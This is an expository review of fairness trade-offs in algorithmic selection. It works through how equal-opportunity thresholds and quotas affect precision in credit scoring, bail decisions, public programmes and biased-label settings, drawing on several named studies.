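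Reich notes that data are costly to collect, and that when thresholds are low, better data can move more of the disadvantaged group below the threshold than above it. The extra answers reduced the scores' average squared error only modestly, from 0.098 to 0.092. The method also involves asking poorer applicants to disclose more about their private lives than others do. Reich did not test the two measures together, though the theorem on refinements implies that a lender bound by equal opportunity would also do at least as well with better data.

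### Worst cases and typical ones

None of these papers measures how often a selector knows so much more about one group than another. Bachmat and Livni Navon give examples of unequal information. The quality of medical histories differs between demographic groups, scouts know more about older children than younger ones, and funders know more about established researchers than new ones. These are good reasons to expect gaps in information, but a funder still knows something about a new researcher. Garg, Kim and Reingold add that it can be impossible to tell whether a group's outcomes are inherently harder to predict or the selector lost information, for instance by training its model mostly on the majority. More data would help only if the selector lost information.

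An unlimited price means that, for any number, someone can construct a population in which the price exceeds it. The proof does not show that such populations are likely, and Bachmat and Livni Navon leave the price for particular kinds of score distribution to future work. An agency with a calibrated score can still work out how equal opportunity would affect its own precision before it selects anyone, by adding up the scores of the people it would select.

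## Recalculations on credit and bail records

Researchers have done calculations of this kind on old records with known outcomes. They choose thresholds that meet a fairness requirement, apply them to the people in the records, and count what would have changed. One early recalculation, using credit scores, estimated that equalising error rates would reduce profit by about 7%. Another, using records of defendants awaiting trial, estimated that it would increase violent crime by about 7%. In both cases, precision would probably fall by about one percentage point.

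### A lender with 301,536 credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tested their requirement on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, using data from a Federal Reserve report to Congress. A person counts as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The data cover Asian, black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people.

The lender in this case breaks even on a borrower with an 82% chance of not defaulting, which corresponds to a score of 620. It therefore loses 82 units on a default for every 18 it earns from a borrower who pays. The most profitable rule sets a separate cutoff for each race, at the score where 82% of borrowers of that race do not default. The table shows the share of this maximum profit that each of the other rules earns.

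| Rule | Share of maximum profit | Largest possible fall in precision, same number of loans |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind (one cutoff for all) | 99.3% | 0.1 points |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | 1.3 points |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% | 3.6 points |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% | 5.4 points |

The race-blind rule loses a little profit because the same score corresponds to different default rates in different groups. Equal opportunity earns 6.5% less profit than the race-blind rule.

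Hardt and colleagues report neither precision nor the number of loans, and they show the score distributions only as graphs. But profit limits how far precision can fall, which is where the last column comes from. With these gains and losses,

profit = number of loans × (100 × precision − 82).

A loan earns at most 18 units, even with perfect precision, so if the number of loans stays the same, a 7.2% loss of profit is at most 1.3 units per loan, or 1.3 percentage points of precision.

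Suppose 95% of borrowers pay under the most profitable rule and the average loan earns 13 units. Equal opportunity reduces this to about 12.1 units, which corresponds to a precision of 94.1%. If the lender also made 10% more loans, precision would be 93.0%, and if it made 10% fewer, precision would be 95.4%. The drop in profit looks large next to these changes in precision because the lender's margin is thin, so a few more defaults noticeably reduce it.

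Equal opportunity changes decisions only for marginal borrowers. The most profitable rule requires the same 82% chance of repayment from every group, but it accepts a much smaller share of the black people who would repay than of the white or Asian people who would. Equal opportunity lowers the cutoff for black applicants and raises it for the group whose reliable borrowers qualify most easily. The lender therefore makes some loans that it expects to lose money on and refuses some that it expects to profit from. For example, it expects to lose 12 units by lending to a borrower with a 70% chance of repaying, and it gives up an expected profit of 3 units by refusing one with an 85% chance.

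Demographic parity moves the cutoffs further in the same direction, until black people who would repay a loan qualify more easily than people in other groups who would. Equalized odds costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because credit scores predict default best for white people, and the lender isn't allowed to use that extra accuracy. It also makes the lender more cautious, so reliable borrowers in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan. If the lender makes fewer loans as a result, precision falls by less than the table's 3.6 points and might not fall at all.

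These percentages don't predict a real lender's losses, because they count defaults on any account. At a score of 620, 18% of people default on some account, but only about 2% default on any particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because its higher default rate makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see.

### Detaining 30% of defendants in Broward County

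Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected for its investigation of COMPAS. They trained a model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, using everything on file except race. The model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS.

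Every rule the researchers compared detains 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rates as medium or high risk. For each fairness requirement, they found the thresholds that met it while preventing as much violent crime as possible. They fitted the model and thresholds on a random 70% of the defendants, measured the results on the rest, and averaged over 100 random splits.

With a single threshold, 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants would be detained. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the rates are 32% and 14%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use the term "predictive equality" for the requirement that these last two rates be equal.

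Requiring equal false-positive rates for detention is the same as equal opportunity if release is the selection and a positive is someone who would not commit a violent crime. Each group's true-positive rate for release is then one minus its false-positive rate for detention, so equalising one rate across groups also equalises the other. Under the single threshold, the true-positive rate for release is 68% for black defendants and 86% for white defendants.

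| Requirement | Detainees who are low-risk | Added violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates for detention | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low-risk" here means only that the single threshold would have released the person. For each low-risk person the court detains, it releases a higher-risk person. Under equal false-positive rates, the court detains more white defendants and fewer black defendants.

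The change in precision depends on how many released people commit violent crimes. Suppose a single threshold releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of those released would commit a violent crime. Equalizing false-positive rates then requires releasing 42 of the 300 detainees (14%) and detaining 42 other people in their place, which adds about five violent crimes (7% of 70). Precision, the share of released people who commit no violent crime, falls from 90% to 89.3%. On average, the person released in each swap is about 12 percentage points more likely to commit a violent crime than the person detained instead.

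An increase of five crimes per thousand defendants is a small change in precision, but each crime has a victim, and a court may reasonably give a crime more weight than a bank gives a default. The estimate is also rough. Each test sample has about 1,000 people, so a 7% increase is only a handful of crimes. Averaging over 100 splits removes the variation from how the records were split, but not from which 3,377 people were in them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give no margin of error for the estimates.

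The results also cover only exact equality. If many defendants score close to the threshold, losses grow with the square of the number of swaps, which suggests that closing half the gap would add less than 2% to violent crime.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the harm of wrongful detention without separate thresholds. Courts could collect more data to improve the predictions, or raise the threshold for everyone to detain fewer people. They could also replace jail with supervision in the community, which makes each mistake less harmful. The calculation fixes the detention rate at 30%, which rules out raising the threshold, and it treats every detention as equally harmful.

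### A dispute over the cost in criminal justice

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reject the conclusion that fairness increases crime. They used a larger set of COMPAS records, with 60,789 observations, and trained models to reproduce COMPAS's high-risk and low-risk labels. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be labeled high risk in COMPAS's records, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions of an ordinary model trained on those records.

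Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then used Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit, to produce 30 models that came progressively closer to demographic parity. In their main plot, accuracy falls as the gap in selection rates narrows. From the most accurate model to the most equal one, accuracy drops from 76% to 53% for black people and from 82% to 78% for others. But "accuracy" here means agreement with COMPAS's label. A model closer to parity has to disagree with COMPAS more often, so the plot alone is weak evidence of how well the models predict reoffending.

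The researchers compared the predictions with what people did, using a smaller file that records whether each person reoffended within two years. They corrected an error in ProPublica's version, which had applied a two-year cutoff to non-reoffenders but not to reoffenders. The appendix gives counts for 1,244 people, which let us calculate precision. A positive is someone who did not reoffend, and selection means a low-risk label.

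| Model | People labelled low-risk | Precision | TPR, black people | TPR, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint, first run | 944 | 75.5% | 82% | 94% |
| Demographic parity | 1,221 | 65.5% | 99% | over 99% |
| No constraint, second run | 813 | 81.4% | 73% | 90% |
| Equalized odds | 1,025 | 74.5% | 92% | 97% |

In both runs, precision falls by much more than in the Broward County study, in large part because more people are selected. The demographic-parity model labels 98% of people low-risk, so it meets the requirement by hardly distinguishing between them. Its precision is almost the same as the 64.5% base rate. Compared with the unconstrained model, it adds a net 277 people to the low-risk group, of whom 31% did not reoffend. Choosing at random from those the unconstrained model had labelled high-risk would have done about as well, at 30%.

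The equalized-odds run is closer to a test of equal opportunity. It narrows the gap in true-positive rates from 17 percentage points to 5, although the false-positive rates still differ by 21 points. Because the models were trained on COMPAS's labels, a constraint that holds for those labels might not hold for actual reoffending. The model adds a net 212 people to the low-risk group, and 48% of them did not reoffend, compared with 33% for people drawn at random from those previously labelled high-risk. The counts don't show how precise the unconstrained model would have been if it had also labelled 1,025 people low-risk, so they can't separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of releasing more people.

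Cofone and Khern-am-nuai do not deny that more people labelled low-risk go on to be arrested. They mainly argue that arrest is a biased measure of crime, so some of the apparent mistakes are not real. If that is right, the calculation overstates the increase in mistakes, but these records can't be used to measure by how much, because they contain arrests and not crimes. Their disagreement with Corbett-Davies and colleagues is therefore mostly about whether arrests are a good measure of crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also used a different outcome, counting only arrests for violent crime.

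Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's second argument does not depend on biased arrests. Other researchers have found that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models, some with smaller gaps between groups. A developer who looks for such a model may be able to reduce the gap without losing accuracy. This is plausible for real models, which fall short of the best possible score. However, the 30 models in the main plot don't demonstrate it, since the more equal ones were less accurate.

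Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that mortgage records give equivalent results, citing Khern-am-nuai's 2023 study with Leying Zou. The study used American mortgage applications from 2019 and a training method that reduced the gap in approval rates between black applicants and others from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5. Approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for black applicants and from 148,611 to 157,679 for others. Overall accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points, and the false-positive rate rose by 362%.

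A "false positive" in that study is an application that the model approved but the original lender had refused. The study trained its model on past approvals, not repayment, so the extra approvals may or may not have been bad loans. Unlike the credit-score case, the study doesn't measure the precision that matters to a lender, which is the share of approved applicants who repay.

### Estimating the best trade-off the data allow

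A constrained model may do worse because the requirement conflicts with good prediction in that population, or because the model and training method are poor. To tell these apart, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve at each size of gap between groups, without training a fair model.

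For each person, the method needs only their group and a *soft label*, which is the probability that they are a positive. It then works as follows:

1. Divide the sample in two. Use one part to estimate the share of the population who are positives in each group.
2. Pick a price λ for the gap in true-positive rates, and put it and those shares into the formulas for the best cutoffs, with both kinds of mistake costing the same.
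3. Apply the cutoffs to the other part of the sample, and add up soft labels to get the expected true-positive rates and the expected error rate.
4. Try a new λ, halving the range each time, until the gap is small enough. Each λ gives one point on the curve of gap against error.

The third step needs no recorded outcomes. Suppose a group has three people with soft labels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the cutoff is 0.5. The rule selects the first two, who account for 1.5 of the group's 1.8 expected positives, so the true-positive rate is 83%. The expected number of mistakes is 0.8, of which 0.1 + 0.4 comes from the two people selected and 0.3 from the person rejected.

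A developer can compare a real model with the resulting curve. Suppose a lender's model misjudges 15% of applicants without a constraint and 20% under equal opportunity. If the lowest possible error rates are 14% and 15%, the requirement itself accounts for one percentage point of the increase, and the lender could in principle avoid the other four with a better model. If the lowest possible rates are 14% and 19%, almost all of the increase is unavoidable with the information the lender has.

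Sharma and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known probabilities, on photographs, and on Adult, a standard income-prediction dataset. About 50 people had classified each photograph, and the soft label was the share who gave a particular answer. For Adult, a simple statistical model supplied the soft labels. Under equal opportunity, the estimated curve was below the results of all the existing methods they tested. Some of those methods had error rates well above the lowest possible even when the constraint was too loose to matter, which suggests that studies using them overestimate how much fairness constraints increase error.

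Nobody has yet published such a curve for the credit or bail records, and it would be harder to draw. Fifty people can classify the same photograph, but each loan has only one outcome, so the probability of default has to be estimated with a model. The estimated minimum will be too low if the model is overconfident and too high if it ignores useful information, in which case part of the apparent conflict is again due to a weak model. The method also needs much larger samples when positives are rare in one group.

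The curve shows error rates, not precision, and the number of people selected varies along it. Averaging the same soft labels over the people selected would give the precision of the selection.

### What old records leave out

Recalculations work best when the records contain outcomes for everyone, including people the selector would have refused. The credit data come close, because a default on any account shows up whether or not a particular lender approved the person. The Broward County data are less complete, because they include only defendants who spent two years outside a correctional facility without an arrest for violence or were arrested for violence within that time. People incarcerated for long periods are therefore mostly missing, and they may differ from the others in ways that would change the thresholds.

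A recalculation also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. In the credit case, a person who paid their existing debts in 2003 counts as someone who would still have paid with an additional loan. But the extra debt might push some borrowers into default, or a cheaper loan might keep others out of it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues similarly note that lending more to minority groups might eventually lead to a more productive distribution of wealth, though their own measure counts only immediate costs and benefits.

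Finally, the calculations assume that officials follow the thresholds. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe two American studies in which risk scores did not work as intended. After Kentucky made pretrial risk assessment compulsory, missed court appearances and pretrial crime increased. In Virginia, judges changed their sentencing when they first received risk scores, then relied on them less over time. Their sentences for defendants under 23 were almost 30% shorter than for older defendants with the same risk, and the researchers detected no fall in crime.

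## Tests on public programmes

A public agency that wants equal true-positive rates has to set its thresholds from past outcomes, then apply them to people whose outcomes it doesn't know yet. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested thresholds on a later period, a step missing from the credit and bail recalculations. They used records from four settings, and in each one equalising the true-positive rates changed average precision by less than one percentage point.

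### Four settings with limited places

Johnson County, Kansas, wants to offer mental-health support to people before they return to jail. Its model covers residents with a history of mental-health need who left jail in the past three years, and the county has enough staff to contact 500 of them in four months. In San Jose, California, inspectors can't visit all of the city's 4,500 or so apartment buildings and other multi-unit properties every year, so a model ranks them by their risk of a serious violation. El Salvador's education ministry can afford to support only some of the students who might drop out. The test uses yearly cohorts of about 300,000 students in the state of San Salvador.

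The researchers invented the fourth programme so that others could repeat the work with public data. The data come from DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers ask the public to pay for classroom supplies. About a third of these projects fall short of their funding target. The imagined programme would advise 1,000 projects every two months.

| Setting | What counts as a positive | Groups compared | Places | Base rate | Test cohorts |
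|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County | Person booked into jail within a year | White and non-white people | 500 | 12% | 10 |
| San Jose | Property with a violation within a year | Neighbourhoods with median income above and below $55,000 | 500 | 43% | 9 |
| El Salvador | Student who doesn't return the next year | Students much older than their classmates, and others | 10,000 | 25% | 5 |
| DonorsChoose | Project not fully funded within four months | Schools with more and less poverty | 1,000 | 24% | 10 |

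In all four programmes, the people selected receive help, so the main harm is failing to select someone who needs it. The researchers therefore chose equal true-positive rates as their measure of fairness.

Before any adjustment, the models were already useful, with precision about twice the base rate in three settings and more than four times the base rate in Johnson County. But scarce places limit the true-positive rate. If half of the 10,000 students selected in El Salvador would have dropped out, the programme reaches 5,000 of about 75,000 dropouts, a true-positive rate of 7%.

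### Carrying quotas into the next period

The method turns equal opportunity into a quota for each group:

1. Train a model on an early cohort and use it to score a later cohort whose outcomes are already known.
2. Rank the people in each group from the highest score to the lowest. Next to each person, write the share of the group's positives found by that point in the list.
3. Merge the groups' lists in order of that share, starting with the smallest, and take the first k people.
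4. Count how many of the k come from each group. These counts are the quotas.
5. Retrain the model with the later cohort included, score a new cohort, and fill each group's quota with its highest scorers.

Suppose an agency has 500 places. In the cohort with known outcomes, the 300 highest scorers in group A include 15% of A's positives, and the 200 highest scorers in group B include 15% of B's. The agency therefore sets quotas of 300 and 200, and in the next period it selects that many of the highest scorers from each group, whatever their scores. Fixed score thresholds would be riskier because scores drift over time, so the agency could select too many people or too few.

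The researchers measured precision and the true-positive rates only on the new cohort in the last step. They then moved all the cohorts forward in time and repeated the process. They chose the model with the highest precision after the adjustment. Choosing the most precise model before the adjustment and then adjusting it worked equally well.

### Changes of less than one point

The first experiment used a single test period in Johnson County and a large set of models. Before the adjustment, every model had a substantial gap in true-positive rates between white and non-white people. The adjustment changed precision by an average of −0.0006, with a standard deviation of 0.0087 across models. With 500 places, that is an average loss of 0.3 true positives, though individual models commonly gained or lost about four.

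Rodolfa and colleagues then ran the full set of cohorts in all four settings. They measured each gap as a ratio, so a gap of 50% means one group's true-positive rate is one and a half times the other's. The original gaps ranged from 50% in Johnson County, in favour of white people, to as much as 250% in El Salvador. The quotas greatly reduced these gaps. Average precision with and without the quotas differed by less than one percentage point in each setting, with p-values of 0.47 in San Jose, 0.71 in El Salvador, 0.83 for DonorsChoose and 0.84 in Johnson County.

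One percentage point is five people in Johnson County and 100 students in El Salvador.

The quotas worked less reliably for small groups. When the researchers divided the Johnson County records into white, black and Hispanic people, the gap between white and black people nearly disappeared. The gap between white and Hispanic people varied more from one cohort to the next, and Hispanic people made up only about 11% of each cohort. Results for small groups were even less reliable with a more elaborate method that picked the best model for each group separately. A model that looks best on a small group may have done well by chance. It then seems to need fewer places to find the group's positives than it really does, so the group's quota is set too low. In a resampling experiment, this method did as well as the simpler one once Hispanic people made up more than 20% of the population.

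### How small a loss could the tests detect?

A p-value of 0.84 means that a difference at least as large as the one observed would be common if there were no true difference. It does not mean that the true difference is probably zero, and with five to ten cohorts, a small real loss could easily produce such a result.

The small-adjustment formula gives an idea of what loss to expect. Suppose Johnson County's 500 highest scorers include 290 positives, and the true-positive rate for white people is one and a half times the rate for non-white people. If 60% of all positives are white, equalising the rates takes about 60 swaps between people whose chance of returning to jail is around 45%. Suppose also that, near the threshold, there are 20 white and 10 non-white people for each percentage point of probability. The formula then gives a loss of 2.7 true positives, and precision falls from 58.0%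 to 57.5%. (The precision is about what Johnson County's model achieved on past records, but the other figures are invented.)

A loss of this size could not be distinguished from chance in any single cohort. Each swap replaces one uncertain outcome with another, and over 60 swaps the number of true positives would vary by about five in either direction. Precision would therefore rise in roughly three cohorts out of ten, even though the adjustment lowers it on average.

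Averaging over ten independent cohorts would give a margin of error of about 0.8 points, which is small enough to detect a loss of two points but still too wide to detect a loss of half a point reliably. The real margin is probably wider because the cohorts overlap. In Johnson County, they are four months apart and each covers a year of outcomes, so the same jail booking can count in three of them.

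This calculation compares the two selections within each cohort. A test that compared only the two overall averages would be much weaker. If precision varied by five points from cohort to cohort, that test's margin with ten cohorts would be nearly five points.

The better evidence is therefore the size of the measured differences, which are all under one point. They make a loss like the training course's 8 points very unlikely in these settings. They can't distinguish no loss from a loss of half a point, and the swap argument implies the expected loss is slightly above zero if the scores are calibrated. An agency that wants a firmer answer could decide in advance what loss it would accept, say one point, and check whether the whole margin of error lies below that.

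The four settings are also not a random sample. Three come from the research group's own partnerships with governments, and the group has worked on more than 100 such projects.

### Two explanations for the small loss

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons for their result and leave both to future research. One is that when an agency can select only a few people, the threshold is high and positives are common on both sides of it, so a small change in the thresholds is enough to close the gap in true-positive rates.

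In the Johnson County example, equalising true-positive rates requires moving about 27 true positives from one group's total to the other's. This takes 60 swaps when people near the threshold have a 45% chance of being positives, and would take 180 if they had a 15% chance. The loss in precision grows with the square of the number of swaps, so it would be nine times as large with 180 swaps if the number of people near the threshold were the same.

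However, lower scores are usually more common, which reduces the loss again. Suppose an agency halves its places, and this also halves both the number of swaps and the number of people near the threshold. By the formula, the loss of true positives halves too, so precision falls by the same amount as before. Having fewer places therefore doesn't by itself make the fall in precision smaller. The Johnson County results fit this, since precision with and without the quotas was nearly identical at every number of places tested.

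The other suggested reason is that the models predicted about equally well for each group. The formula supports this reason more clearly, because a model that predicts less accurately for one group usually leaves a wider gap in true-positive rates to close and fewer people from that group near the threshold. The programme for gifted children was the extreme case, where losses have no upper limit.

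### Los Angeles

An earlier project by some of the same researchers did find a fall in precision. *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) describes work with a unit of the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office that tries to keep people with repeated minor offences out of jail. The unit prepares social service plans for people in advance and uses them if those people come back with a new case. It could prepare about 150 plans at a time. On 1 January 2017 there were 415,614 people to choose from, and 4.4% of them had a new case or jail booking in the next six months.

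Of the 150 people the model scored highest, 109 came back, a precision of 72.7%. Hispanic people were underrepresented among them compared with their share of everyone who came back. Equalising the true-positive rates lowered precision to 70.7%, meaning that three fewer of the 150 people selected came back.

A change of three could be due to chance, since luck alone could move the count by about four if the adjustment replaced 30 of the 150 people. The count also fell by more than three without any fairness requirement when the researchers tested the original model on the second half of 2017, where precision was 69% (104 of 150). The comparison with equal rates seems to use the same six months to set the quotas and to measure precision, so it is a weaker test than the later ones.

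The City Attorney's Office could also have offered more plans. Keeping the original 150 people and adding enough from the underrepresented groups to raise every group to the highest true-positive rate would have taken 218 plans. That rate was only 0.81%, so the larger programme would still have reached fewer than one in a hundred of the people who came back.

Researchers offered the office another version, which set higher true-positive rates for groups with higher base rates. They hoped it would narrow existing differences in how often people return to the criminal justice system. With 150 places, this version's precision was also 70.7%.

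Precision is unusually easy to keep measuring in this programme because the unit acts only after a person returns, so its help can't prevent the outcome that the model predicts. By contrast, if a participant in a job-training scheme finds work, nobody can tell whether they would have stayed unemployed without the training.

### Choosing a fairer model instead

Many agencies would prefer to avoid separate thresholds. They could instead train a large number of models and pick one with a small gap. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) compared this approach and several others with group quotas in the same four settings.

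| Method | Effect on the gap | Effect on precision |
|---|---|---|
| Group quotas | Removed or nearly removed in all four | Negligible |
| Choosing a fairer model | Closed for DonorsChoose, still 27% in Johnson County, no improvement in San Jose | Nearly half lost for DonorsChoose, a large loss in Johnson County |
| Deleting the group from the data | Smaller for DonorsChoose and El Salvador, slightly larger in Johnson County, unchanged in San Jose | Moderate loss in El Salvador |
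| Training with a fairness constraint | Slightly smaller in three, larger in El Salvador | Varied |

Resampling the training data, for example to include equal numbers from each group, had no consistent effect. One version, applied to DonorsChoose, resulted in no correct selections from one of the groups.

The constrained training method failed because it equalises error rates at the model's usual cutoff, a probability of one half. An agency with 500 places selects the 500 people with the highest scores, and the constraint doesn't apply to that selection. Lamba and colleagues point out that the method might work well for a selector with no fixed number of places.

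Choosing a fairer model loses so much precision because it changes the whole ranking, whereas separate thresholds replace only people near the cutoff. A less accurate model misplaces people at every level, including some whose outcomes the better model predicted with near certainty. The choice is also limited to models someone has already trained, and perhaps none of them has both a small gap in true-positive rates and good precision.

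The Los Angeles researchers use a related point to answer the objection that separate thresholds treat people with the same risk differently. When an agency picks a fairer but less accurate model, some people also miss out on places they would have had under the more accurate model. Nobody can see who they are, whereas an agency that uses separate thresholds can count the people who lose places.

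### Results from other researchers

The tests on Johnson County, San Jose, El Salvador, DonorsChoose and Los Angeles all come from one group of collaborators. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) reports on a field trial of the Johnson County model. It repeats the earlier finding of no loss in precision, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

Goethals and colleagues ran an independent test on six standard research datasets. They selected the same number of people with and without the fairness requirement, and varied the share selected from 1% to 100%. The table gives the average loss of precision in percentage points.

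| Dataset and prediction | Groups | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity | Share selected where the loss was largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: high income | Women and men | 0.9 | 2.5 | Low |
| COMPAS: low risk of reoffending | Black people and others | 1.4 | 2.6 | Low |
| Dutch census: high-level occupation | Women and men | 0.7 | 2.8 | Medium |
| Law schools: passing the bar exam | Non-white and white students | 0.3 | 0.5 | High |
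| CelebA: celebrity wearing earrings in a photo | Men and women | 0.9 | 6.9 | Low |
| Fitzpatrick17k: skin cancer in a photo | Darker and lighter skin | 0.0 | 0.1 | Low |

On average, equal opportunity again lowered precision by about a point or less. But these averages include cases where the selector takes nearly everyone and the requirement can therefore change little. In four of the six datasets, the loss was largest when the selector took few people, as most public programmes do.

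Goethals and colleagues therefore agree only partly with the finding from the public programmes. They find that the loss is negligible at very low selection rates only if the base rate is much higher than the share selected and the model predicts well. Both groups then contain more likely positives than there are places, so the selector can replace a likely positive from one group with one from the other at almost no loss. El Salvador meets the first condition, with a base rate of 25% and places for about 3% of students, and so does San Jose, with a base rate of 43% and a selection rate of 11%.

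They also tested whether the loss of precision stays small when predictive quality is similar across groups. When they added random noise to the data for women in the Adult dataset, the loss under equal opportunity rose faster than under demographic parity. When they added noise to everyone's data, the loss under equal opportunity fell, because the model then predicted almost as badly for men as for women. Making the disadvantaged group smaller also reduced the loss, because fewer selections had to change.

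These datasets do not come from real programmes, and the researchers did not test their quotas on a later period. The noise experiments are still the most direct evidence for the second explanation, because they change only one group's data.

Two other studies report little conflict between fairness and performance, but they measure fairness differently. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) found almost no loss when it required racial groups to have similar rates of either housing support or good outcomes. Under its rule for equal allocation, 62.5% of people had good outcomes, about 5% more than under the historical allocation. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) added property details to simulated tax valuations. Accuracy and fairness improved together in 907 of the 908 American counties with significant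 changes, though tax assessors value every home and do not have to select among them.

### One threshold under a hard limit

A February 2026 paper reaches a much gloomier conclusion about fairness when places are limited. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, require a single threshold for everyone, because American law forbids separate cutoffs in employment tests and they expect similar trouble in lending. Their method looks for the threshold that minimises

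α × false-negative rate + β × false-positive rate + γ × gap in true-positive rates,

where the selector chooses the three weights. If that threshold would select more people than there are places, the method raises it until the number fits.

In 80.8% of 9,000 test configurations, the limit on places set the threshold, so the weights made no difference. With places for a quarter of the population, the method selected 70% of positives in census income data, 41% in COMPAS records and 44% in a diabetes dataset. The gaps in true-positive rates between groups were 25, 32 and 1 percentage points, respectively. The paper concludes that capacity must come before fairness goals.

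The single threshold causes this more than the shortage of places does. With one threshold and one set of scores, filling every place determines who is selected, so the gap can be reduced only by leaving places empty. In the COMPAS data, a larger weight on fairness narrowed the gap by 16% but lowered the overall true-positive rate by 19%, so the groups were no closer in relative terms. The group quotas in Johnson County and El Salvador also kept to a hard limit on places, and they closed most of the gap with every place filled.

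Singh and colleagues also report that equalized odds did no better than a lottery at the same capacity. This result must come from how they built the comparison, because it can't be a general consequence of requiring equalized odds. If a score is informative for both groups, both ROC curves lie above the line that a lottery would give, so the groups can share a point above that line too.

The law may limit a public agency's use of group quotas. The Los Angeles study by Rodolfa and colleagues describes a disagreement among legal scholars over *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court employment case. Some think its reasoning might forbid adjusting an algorithm's results by race after the fact. Others reply that the harm in that case came from taking back a benefit already awarded, which an agency avoids if it sets its quotas before selecting anyone.

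## When the recorded outcomes are wrong

The programme tests and the recalculations all measured precision against recorded outcomes. In the Broward County results, for instance, arrests stood in for crimes. If the records miss more positives in one group than in another, equal opportunity can lower measured precision while raising the share of selected people who are truly positive.

Suppose there are 160 places and two groups, A and B. Each group contains 80 people with a 0.8 chance of being positive and 80 with a 0.4 chance. The records include every positive in A but only a random 37.5% of those in B. A model trained on these records scores people in A correctly but gives people in B scores of 0.3 instead of 0.8 and 0.15 instead of 0.4.

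| Selection | From A | From B | Recorded precision | True precision | TPR in A | TPR in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold | 160 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Equal opportunity | 80 | 80 | 55% | 80% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

With a common threshold, the selector takes everyone in A, because even A's weaker half scores 0.4. Equal opportunity replaces that half with the best 80 people from B. Each swap appears in the records to lose 0.1 of a true positive, but it actually gains 0.4. No other choice of 160 people would have higher expected precision.

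The selector can find this selection without knowing that the records are wrong. If they show a random share ρ of a group's positives, then

recorded TPR = (ρ × true positives) / (ρ × all positives) = true TPR

recorded precision = (ρ × true positives) / people selected = ρ × true precision.

In B, the selection includes 64 of the 96 actual positives, but the records show 24 of 36. The true-positive rate is two thirds either way, but precision appears to be 30% when it is actually 80%.

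However, the records would look the same if B's people really had chances of 0.3 and 0.15, and equal opportunity would then lower true precision from 60% to 55%. If the records show a fraction ρ of B's positives, the true chance for B's better half is 0.3/ρ. The swaps raise precision only if this chance is above 0.4, so equal opportunity helps here if the records show fewer than three quarters of B's positives.

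### Blum and Stangl's conditions

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, work out when learning from biased records under equal opportunity produces the rule that is most accurate on the true data. They assume that this rule accepts the same share of each group, and that a person is a positive with probability 1 − η if accepted and η if rejected, where η is below one half and the same for both groups. The two groups therefore have equal base rates.

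Group A's records are correct. Those of group B, a share r of the population, have two kinds of error. Some people are missing from the data, with each positive kept with probability β_pos and each negative with probability β_neg. Each remaining positive is then recorded as a negative with probability ν.

A learner that simply minimises recorded mistakes will reject all of B if recorded negatives outnumber recorded positives even among B's best candidates. Blum and Stangl prove that adding equal opportunity, measured on the same faulty records, recovers the best rule if

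(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_pos(1 − 2ν) − ηβ_neg] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_neg − ηβ_pos(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The proof narrows the choice to three rules: the best one, rejecting everyone and accepting everyone. The first inequality means that the best rule makes fewer recorded mistakes than rejecting everyone, and the second means that it makes fewer than accepting everyone. Under equal opportunity, a learner that rejects all of B must also reject all of A, which adds many recorded mistakes because A's records are correct.

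If nobody is missing from the data, the second condition always holds and the first becomes

r × ν < (1 − 2η) / (2(1 − η)).

Without equal opportunity, ν itself must be below that limit. With η = 0.2, the limit is 0.375, so an unconstrained learner fails once the records mislabel more than 37.5% of B's positives. The constrained learner tolerates up to 75% if the groups are the same size, and any share below 100% if B is a quarter of the population.

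Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show that the two conditions are also necessary. They extend the result to populations where η varies between people, as long as it never exceeds some limit below one half and the base rates stay equal. For arbitrary score distributions, they prove a similar result only for people outside a middle band of uncertain cases. They also find that recovery eventually fails if negatives go missing as well as positives and the same losses keep repeating, as in a long data pipeline.

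### Other fairness requirements on the same records

Equalized odds can rule out the best selection. In the 160-place example, selecting 80 people from each group gives both groups an actual false-positive rate of 25%. But B's mislabelled positives are recorded as negatives, so its recorded rate is 45%. Blum and Stangl show that equalized odds works when B's positives are missing from the data, but not when they are mislabelled.

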